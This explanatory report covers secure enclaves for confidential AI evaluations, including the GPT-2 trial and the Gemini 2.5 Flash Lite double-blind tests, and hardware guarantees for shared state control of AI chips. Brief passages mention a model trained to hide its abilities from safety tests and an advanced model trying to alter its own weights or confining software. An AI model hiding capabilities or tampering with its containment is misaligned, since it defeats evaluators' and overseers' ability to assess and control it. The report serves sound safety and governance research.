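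### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old, openly available language model, in place of one of its own. AISI provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of confidential questions. With nothing valuable at risk, the two organisations could concentrate on how joint approval works in practice.

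Each organisation set up a server to hold its asset and a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules about which assets it could use, who would get the results and when it could run. Staff on both sides read all the code and signed it. Their servers then sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave used an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to offer this kind of protection. It ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. Both organisations had a log of every action in the project.

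The test put five rows of data through a small model. Creating, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, and people spent the rest agreeing on the program.

That is close to a best case. It excludes the time each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part, which Trask and colleagues listed as a burden to assess but gave no figure for. Real evaluators also need to adapt and rerun their tests, and at the same pace, 20 revisions would take about nine hours of joint meetings.

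Developers usually give evaluators days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, which is awkward for organisations in different time zones.

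Participants in the 2024 trial thought the software showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon that shows a web connection is secure. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes a similar problem. A designer who had led earlier work on an OpenMined platform interviewed AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023, and found that even when enclaves worked as intended, people struggled to interpret the security guarantees and were unsure how the software would enforce their rules. The designer's prototypes let each party vote on a proposed computation and showed non-technical staff how it would affect their data.

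An icon like the browser's lock could save time by showing that an enclave had run the approved program. It would not show whether the program should have been approved, just as a dishonest website can have a lock icon if its connection is encrypted.

### Real weights and unseen questions

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They called these *double-blind* because the developer couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI ran the first and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second.

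AVERI used MLCommons' reserved prompts, which suppliers had written under strict non-disclosure terms. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report describes the AVERI test in much more detail than the Singapore one.

| | 2024 trial | AVERI test | Singapore test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (private) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (private) |
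| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Reserved safety prompts from MLCommons | The institute's own prompts |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google | Google |
| Could reviewers inspect all the code? | Yes | No | Not reported |

In the AVERI test, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, which its staff then judged. Hiding the answers from Google DeepMind mattered because an answer often reveals the question. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a particular poison may name the poison in its refusal.

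Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a leading developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of its weights to keep a benchmark secret. AVERI's realistic alternative to an enclave was therefore to send its questions to Google. The risk of contaminating a benchmark this way seems to be growing, because research cited by Trask and colleagues found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

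### How each side checks the machine

Before sending anything secret, each side needs evidence that the machine is a genuine enclave running the agreed software. Attestation provides this evidence through a chain of checks that begins in the factory.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to sign certificates, a signature would no longer prove that a statement came from a genuine chip.

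The chip creates a separate key whenever an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encrypted memory doesn't protect users from the enclave's own software. A program inside could send the questions to an outside address, or an administrator could log in and change the program after everyone had checked it. An enclave for joint evaluations therefore needs an operating system modified to have no remote login, screen or keyboard, and its programs must be able to send only limited messages. The parties then have to confirm that the machine is running this software.

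They do this by having the machine *measure* each layer of software as it loads. A measurement is a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the basic software that starts the machine to the program that runs the evaluation. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints. Together, the layers form the *trusted computing base*, and a flaw in any of them could expose the secrets.

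A fingerprint shows only that the machine is running some fixed piece of software. To find out which, the parties need *reproducible builds*, meaning that anyone who builds the program from its public source code gets exactly the same file. Suppose the machine reports the fingerprint 7F3A for the program that handles the questions (real fingerprints are much longer). An evaluator can read the source code, build the program and check whether its fingerprint is also 7F3A. If someone had added a line that saves the questions to a file, the machine would report a different fingerprint. The evaluator can also let others rebuild the program, because one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose the change.

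The lowest layers are closed software inside the processor, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. Users have to trust the manufacturer for these layers, as they already do when they rely on its certificates. Every customer gets the same software at this level, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one of them. Users can also reject versions older than one they choose.

Finally, the evidence has to be fresh. A dishonest operator could save a report from a clean machine, then alter the software and present the old report. Each party therefore sends a *nonce*, a random number used once, and accepts the report only if it is tied to that number. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The parties use this key to set up their encrypted connections, so their data can go only to the machine that passed the checks.

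Each party runs the checks itself and releases its asset only if every fingerprint matches, so neither has to rely on the other's verdict or on a central checking service.

### From one wary customer to two

Enclaves are designed to protect a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company it doesn't fully trust. The company would need the chip manufacturer's help to read the customer's data or fake a result. An evaluation has two customers, who need protection from each other as well as from the cloud company.

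The *millionaires' problem*, a classic puzzle in cryptography, shows how an enclave can provide this. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a short program that accepts a number from each, announces who sent the larger one, deletes both numbers and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, check that the enclave's signed fingerprints match it, and then send in their balances. They learn who is richer, but not by how much.

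The enclave now protects each millionaire's balance from the other millionaire as well as from the cloud company, because neither millionaire can look inside it or change the program after the checks. If the millionaire who launched the program had added a line that printed both balances, the fingerprint wouldn't match and the other millionaire wouldn't send a number. The result is the same as in secure multi-party computation, and the program runs at nearly ordinary speed, but both millionaires have to trust the hardware.

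The program can't check whether the millionaires enter their true balances. If they can run it repeatedly, one of them could enter invented balances, halving the possible range after each answer, and find the other's balance to the nearest pound in about 23 runs if it was under £8 million. The parties therefore have to agree on how many times a program may run as well as on what it does.

A limit on runs would also help keep benchmark results trustworthy. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and then published the version that scored best. In a jointly approved evaluation, the developer would need the evaluator's consent for all 27 runs.

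### Approving code with parts blacked out

The millionaires can read the whole program because it contains no secrets. In an AI evaluation, the code can be as sensitive as the data. The developer has to supply the *inference code*, which uses the weights to produce answers and may reveal how the developer builds its models. The evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator grades the answers. But if each side hides its code, the other can't tell what it is approving.

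Trask and colleagues solve this by relying on the fact that even a secret program is made of small, ordinary operations. A new kind of neural network layer, for example, may consist of multiplying tables of numbers, adding others and setting negative values to zero. Free software libraries such as PyTorch and JAX have functions for each of these steps, and anyone can read the code for those functions.

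The two sides agree on an *allow-list* of functions that calculate but can't send data out of the enclave. The developer can then black out secret parts of its code, and the enclave checks that those parts call only functions on the list. A tool called syft-restrict does the checking. In a simple case, it might work like this:

| What the developer's code does | What the evaluator sees | Outcome |
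|---|---|---|
| Loads the weights and a question | The code itself | The evaluator decides |
| Multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero | A blacked-out passage | Passes, because every function is on the list |
| Opens a connection and sends the question out | A blacked-out passage | Fails, because the connection function isn't on the list |

The evaluator doesn't learn the order of the calculations, but it knows that the hidden code can't send its questions away.

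The evaluator can hide its grading method in the same way, but that is riskier for the developer. The evaluator receives results from the enclave, so its hidden code could leak weights through them without opening a connection. For example, it could output a thousand weights labeled as scores. Trask and colleagues say the list for the evaluator's code must also exclude functions that could leak the developer's secrets. That may be hard to judge one function at a time, because even addition can copy a number by adding zero to it. It would be safer to give the hidden code only the model's answers and to limit the size and format of its output.

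### Seven steps to a result

An evaluation with OpenMined's PySyft software then goes as follows:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprints and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock assets through the enclave and test their code on those. They can skip this step if both use a standard interface.
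5. Both upload their real assets and their code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reads the other's code, sees proof that the blacked-out parts obey the allow-list, and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The assets are already inside when the two sides vote, so the assets' safety depends on the software that counts the votes. That software is one of the measured layers, so if anyone had altered it before the parties sent their assets, the parties would see a different fingerprint.

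The only special power of the party that launches the enclave is to switch it off. This adds little to its existing veto. It could interrupt a test, but a developer who can't see the answers wouldn't know whether the test was going badly.

### Where the pilot fell short of the design

The AVERI test used a machine with one H100 and an Intel processor. Google couldn't apply the allow-list to everything that ran on it, because the method requires inference code built only from public functions. Gemini's inference code also uses proprietary Google functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering for this project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or rely on the allow-list to cover the rest. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

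This weakened the main promise to the evaluator. Google's model server used a communication channel internal to the machine, but AVERI couldn't tell from the code whether a hidden part also sent the questions elsewhere. The restricted operating system might have blocked such a message, but AVERI couldn't fully check that either. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody can independently reproduce a particular build, because the process uses private signing keys. AVERI could therefore compare the machine's fingerprint with the published one, but couldn't rebuild the system to confirm that the published fingerprint came from the published code.

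Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions, therefore both ran the cloud and checked the evidence about the machine. It could have undermined some of the checks without the chip manufacturer's help.

AVERI's acceptance was still reasonable. Its questions would have been more exposed if it had sent them through Google's ordinary interface, and Google would have risked a scandal by stealing them during a widely publicised test. Even an imperfect enclave helps prevent accidents, such as questions ending up in a log that later becomes training data. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer will accept these restrictions on a real model, but much weaker evidence that the restrictions could stop a developer determined to read the questions. Trask and colleagues describe the weaknesses openly,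 but they report no attempt to break the protection. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. A test by hostile outsiders would be more convincing.

They plan to revisit the security problems and the inference code. They hope to standardise attestation so that it takes people almost no effort, like checking the lock icon in a web browser. Part of the remedy has been available since the 2024 trial, when Trask and colleagues pointed out that anyone could run the service that verifies attestations, so an evaluator could insist on one run by an organisation it trusts.

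Choosing the host is harder, because each side has reason to want one it trusts not to tamper with the hardware. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers found in 2025 that physical access to a machine can defeat enclaves from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections, according to SC Media. An evaluator would prefer a machine outside the developer's control, while the developer would prefer to keep its weights in its own data centre. The 2024 trial used a third company's cloud, but the only weights at stake were GPT-2's. A neutral host that both sides could inspect might be a workable compromise, though they would have to trust it too.

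### What the result proves

The technical report gives no scores, so readers can't tell how often Gemini produced dangerous answers. That is understandable in a trial of the method, but the questions can stay secret even if the scores are published. The parties can decide in advance who receives the result. An evaluator that wants to publish it should get the developer's agreement then, because a developer is less likely to agree after seeing a bad score.

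Attestation would make a published score harder to dispute. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) explains that an auditor can prove which evaluation it ran without revealing trade secrets. The developer couldn't then claim that the auditor had used a different program. But the proof wouldn't show that the questions were fair or the grading sensible.

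It also wouldn't show that the tested model was the one customers get. The signed fingerprints cover the software but not the weights, which Google loaded separately. An enclave could fingerprint the weights too, but an evaluator would need a fingerprint from the commercial service for comparison. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that could help. It runs language models in enclaves and provides a publicly verifiable policy that lists which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. If a developer ran its public service this way, an evaluator could check whether customers were getting the model it had tested.

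Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test very advanced models for dangerous skills such as hacking. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the software confining it, the fingerprint would change and the machine would stop. But the measurements they describe happen as the software loads, so the machine would have to keep measuring while the model ran to catch later changes.

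### Looking inside the model

AVERI and the Singapore institute judged Gemini by its answers. Evaluators call this *black-box* access, and it is usually all they get. Some would also like to examine the activations passing between a model's layers, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues argue that this would help evaluators find dangerous abilities that they can miss if they only ask the model questions. Developers worry about their secrets, with some basis, because even an evaluator who sees only the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can work out details of its design, including its size.

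An enclave could run an agreed analysis of the activations and release only the findings. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested this on GLM-5.1, an openly available language model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software, report that the enclave made the analysis 33% to 38% slower. Trask and colleagues give a far lower figure for their own system, under 5%, which they took from a 2023 article by Nvidia.

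The difference comes mainly from the traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations, and the processor can send the GPU a separate instruction for each. To save time, software normally records the sequence once and has the GPU replay it on a single instruction. The tool that copies out activations has to run between operations, so it works only with recording switched off. The processor then has to send every instruction for each token, and the enclave slightly delays each one by encrypting it.

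For GLM-5.1, the enclave added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% with the tool attached. Another set of timings shows how much of the delay comes from losing the recording:

| Setting | Without the enclave | With the enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| Recording off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
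| Recording off, tool attached | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

Switching off the recording made the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave, so most of the slowdown from inspecting the model's internals is unrelated to secrecy. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could keep the recording for every layer that the evaluator isn't examining.

This test measured speed on a model whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't show whether a developer would allow the same analysis of a secret model. The developer would have to decide how much information about the activations could leave the enclave, since enough of it might help someone copy the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements but not the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information anyone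 could extract. The two sides could then approve a type of measurement once instead of arguing over every program.

The largest models are also harder to hide. Many are too large for a single machine, and Trask and colleagues plan to connect groups of enclaves so that they can run a model together. In 2024 they warned that the timing of messages between the GPUs in such a group could reveal information about the model, even if nobody could read the messages. The choice of equipment may also hint at the size of a model's weights, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can regard even that as highly sensitive. Google's partners have disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, which suggests an upper limit on its size.

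### Towards standard agreements

In March 2026, five months before Google DeepMind and its partners announced their pilots, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a cooperative research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial, legal or national security reasons. They will also study AI's effects on productivity and the workforce, where the sensitive material may be an employer's records.

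NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and best practices. These could reduce the human work that took up most of the 2024 trial. If developers and evaluators already accepted the same operating system, allow-list and limits on results, they would only have to negotiate what was unusual about each test. AVERI didn't have an independent party to verify the attestation, and a standard could also require one.

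Under a voluntary standard, the developer can refuse the evaluation altogether. The evaluator can also veto it, but then no test takes place, which may suit a developer with something to hide. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts some pressure on developers by calling for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but it doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. The deepest includes a model's internals and might be suitable when a model's abilities jump sharply or when tools such as enclaves can protect the developer's secrets.

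## Control shared between states over AI chips and models

Joint approval of an AI evaluation binds only developers that agree to take part. Governments have a similar problem, because each hesitates to restrict its own AI industry without proof that its rivals are doing the same. Some researchers want to build shared control into the chips that train and run AI models, so that no government could lift the restrictions alone. No group of states has adopted any of these proposals, and most of the hardware doesn't exist yet.

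*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most detailed of them, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. The paper is the first of three reports that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned on the idea.

### A second processor beside each AI chip

A flexHEG adds a *guarantee processor* and a *secure enclosure* to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small, separate computer that the chip's data and instructions pass through. It can keep records of the chip's work, sign statements about it, and block work that breaks the agreed rules. The secure enclosure is a protective case around the chip and the guarantee processor that stops the chip's owner from simply disconnecting the processor.

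If states only want to verify a chip's past use, it is enough for its case to show inspectors that someone has opened it. Preventing forbidden uses requires a case that disables the chip before an intruder reaches the processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. Cutting the mesh would change its electrical resistance and trigger a burst of high voltage that ruins the chip. The case also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without leaving a gap for a probe.

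David Dalrymple, who conceived the idea, wanted devices that enforced the rules automatically and perfectly, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody could justify that much trust in new hardware, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

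### What the device can check

The guarantee processor can answer technical questions about a computation, with varying reliability.

| Question | How the device could answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation went into this model? | It adds up the operations behind each result | A developer can disguise earlier work as outside data |
| Which data trained it? | It records a fingerprint of each dataset | Someone still has to judge the data |
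| Where is the chip? | It times a signal to or from a trusted server | The answer usually identifies only the country |
| Does the model pass a safety test? | It runs the test and reports the result | A developer may have trained the model to hide its abilities |
| What will people do with the output? | It can't | A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user plans to fix or exploit them |

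Counting operations is the most fully worked-out check. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the first chip added the total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 and count its own work twice. Petrie and Aarne's method sends a log with a separate entry for each chip. Because the log already includes the first chip's 2,000, that chip adds only the other chip's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

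A developer could try to evade a limit by stopping just below it, saving the half-trained model and loading it again as ordinary data. The device could require an auditor's approval for outside data or delay loading it. A delay would slow this kind of evasion considerably but not prevent it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

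### Changing the rules

Each guarantee processor stores a list of the parties that can approve new rules and a public key for each. When someone loads an update, the processor does the following:

1. It calculates the update's fingerprint.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, and counts each signatory only once.
3. It checks that each remaining signature matches the fingerprint.
4. It accepts the update if the number of valid signatures reaches the threshold, k.

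Unlike the holders of a split key, each state has a complete key of its own and can sign without meeting the others.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend that any new rules for AI chips be signed by every member of a small group, probably major states or blocs. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip would then stop working unless its operator had installed a newer set. Without an expiry date, an operator who disliked the new rules could keep the old ones indefinitely.

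If the rules expired before the signatories agreed on new ones, every chip would stop, so one state could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. They considered letting any single state do so, but a state could then sign stricter rules in public while secretly extending the looser ones for its own data centres.

Requiring every state's signature also lets the state most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to insist on a veto, because under a k-of-n threshold other states could impose rules on them. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc.

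### When a state leaves

A state that renounces the agreement can't rewrite the rules on its existing chips without the other signatories' approval. But it can make new chips without guarantee processors or use ones it has hidden. Making new chips takes time, which gives the other signatories a chance to respond.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that states could track new chips because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, for example, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Finding existing chips is harder. The paper cites a search of public sources by the research group Epoch AI, which located large data centres housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller sites.

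Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to ask whether leaving would pay. Staying in the agreement has a value of 1, and both a catastrophe and losing the race have a value of 0. Neither side gains by leaving first if

V × (1 − c) × w < 1

where V is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the side that leaves first wins if there is no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, then 1.5 × 0.9 × w is less than 1 as long as w is below about 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, so even a modest head start could make leaving worthwhile.

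The assumption that the agreement removes all the major risks biases the model in the agreement's favour. Governments would also act on their own estimates of these numbers, so a government that overrates its chances or dismisses the danger might leave even if staying is the better choice under the true numbers.

### How far the hardware has come

In 2025 Petrie and Aarne reported a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. Inspecting and blocking that work would require much more than measuring power. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They thought an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million might have a version ready to deploy in two to four years if it proved easy to attach to existing chips. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, those chips would take roughly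 four to eight years to replace the old ones in frontier development.

That schedule now looks optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and lists on-chip counting of operations, including the flexHEG design, as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also notes that nobody has published figures on how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. Petrie and Aarne believe that states could probably break into the best enclosures now available.

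A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people and simpler equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls for continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared sites. These would use some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power to chips whose use inspectors can't verify, a fallback that needs no new technology.

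### Owning a model together

States could also share control of a particular model. Bluemke and colleagues give three reasons to govern a model jointly. Parties that pool their data, computers or researchers may want a guarantee that they will share the profits. Their interests may later diverge, for example if a company wants to sell a model that the public would rather restrict. And a developer could share control with an outside body to prove that it is obeying a rule, because that body would then know how and when anyone used the model.

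Cost sharing matters most to countries that can't afford to compete alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and argues that mid-sized economies can't close the gap through national efforts.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a consortium to develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), MacAskill labels the proposal work in progress from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to continue.

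*An international project to develop AGI*, a summary from MacAskill's research organisation Forethought, describes a project in which countries would vote in proportion to their stakes and the United States would have 52% of the vote. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centres.

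With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any simple majority vote alone. But if using the model required every part of the weights, a founder with 5% of the votes could block a use that the board had approved. If the United States could assemble enough parts by itself, the split wouldn't restrain it. One of MacAskill's main aims is to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, so the number of parts required matters at least as much as the voting shares. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves voting shares and enforcement to future work.

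Splitting the weights, like splitting a key, protects stored copies but not a model in use. The kill switches are meant to help when a model is running, but whoever controls the building can block a stop signal. Petrie and colleagues point out that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that someone must keep renewing for the chip to work.

FlexHEG chips could let a leading state share the use of a model without sharing control of its development. The state could encrypt the model so that only particular chips in another country could run it. The receiving state could use the model privately and permanently, but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards.

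### Five states and a 3-of-5 rule

Suppose five states put flexHEG chips in all their data centres. Each set of rules for the chips lasts 90 days, and any three states together can change or extend it.

**An urgent safety update.** Engineers discover a bug that makes the chips undercount their operations. Arland, Borland and Corland sign a fix within two days. Dorland wants more time to study the code, and Erland's government has just collapsed. The three signatures are enough to make the fix valid, but a rule requiring all five would have blocked it.

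But a valid fix does nothing until someone installs it, so if the old rules have 80 days left, Dorland can exploit the bug for 80 days. The other states can demand signed proof of which version Dorland's chips are running, but the treaty has to give them the right to that proof and set a penalty for refusal. Rules that expired every week would shorten the delay, but three governments would then have to sign a renewal every week to keep the chips running.

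Arland, Borland and Corland next sign a rule that slows the type of model Dorland's companies use, hoping to force Dorland to share its technology. The chips in Dorland accept the rule because it has three valid signatures. The three states could even sign an update that removes Dorland and Erland from the list of signatories.

A 4-of-5 rule would have let Dorland and Erland block both changes, but it would also have blocked the urgent fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. The chips could require three signatures to adjust a number within a preset range and all five to change the signatories. This works only where a chip can tell the updates apart. A general software repair could contain almost anything, so it would need either the higher threshold or a great deal of trust. Without the higher threshold, Dorland would have only the treaty's terms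 and its own threats of retaliation to protect it.

Erland's new rulers seize a data centre on their territory with 20,000 chips belonging to a company from Arland. The signatures don't prevent this. The chips can't detect the change of owner, and Erland can load the same updates as everyone else. Erland gains computing power but still has to use it within the rules.

If each chip also needed its own licence from any three states, the other states could refuse to renew the stolen chips' licences, and those chips would stop working when their current licences ran out. But Arland, Borland and Corland could use the same power to switch off Dorland's chips during their dispute.

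Erland may then try to open the enclosures. If it can remove the guarantee processor without destroying the chip, signatures and licences no longer matter. It would have to do this to thousands of chips to train a large model, but Aarne and Petrie warn that breaking into one might be enough to steal a model stored on it. Only the enclosure can prevent that, and once it fails, the other states can only use inspections, sanctions and diplomacy.

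### Trusting a chip from another country

Governments have good reason to distrust security hardware that a rival designed or made. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a flaw in a chip could be even harder to find.

Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the designs, letting rival states watch the factories, and testing a random sample of the finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about a 1% chance if ten were sabotaged. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against large-scale cheating on training limits, but a poor one against the theft of a single model.

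Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock unless both processors agreed. A secret weakness in one bloc's processor wouldn't help that bloc, because the other processor would still enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. This design is probably the best option for two rivals that distrust each other, although either could sabotage chips by making its processor disagree. Countries outside both blocs would have to trust the blocs not to collude.

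### Deadlock and capture

Vetoes could also delay an urgent fix, as a unanimous rule would have among the five states. Governments could sign emergency rules in advance for dangers they can foresee, much as the managers of the internet's root key sign fallback versions. A fix for a new bug would still need new signatures. Aarne and Petrie also consider a permanent set of *baseline rules* that chips would return to if the signatories failed to agree. These might allow small clusters and models already approved as safe, so that a dispute would halt the development of new AI but not, for example, a hospital's existing software. But nobody could force users to install a repair if the baseline rules had a flaw.

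Some people would welcome a veto over everything, because advanced AI could then proceed only with the consent of all the major powers. This position is coherent if the main danger is moving too fast, but it is much less attractive when the blocked update would make the chips safe.

The baseline rules would also limit what governments could do if they captured the system and turned it against their opponents or their own citizens. Aarne and Petrie would restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips and exclude personal devices. Dalrymple's original plan went further and included permanent rules forbidding abusive future rules. Writing these permanent rules would require defining terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this.

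One state could also capture the system by secretly learning how to defeat the controls on its own chips. If every signatory had a veto, that state could then refuse to sign any repair, and its rivals would remain bound by rules it no longer followed. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

They think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. The chips would provide proof of what they had done but wouldn't block anything, so if one state cheated, the others could drop their own restrictions immediately. No state could switch off another's chips or hold it to outdated rules. But any government could break its promises overnight, with all its computing power available for the race that followed.
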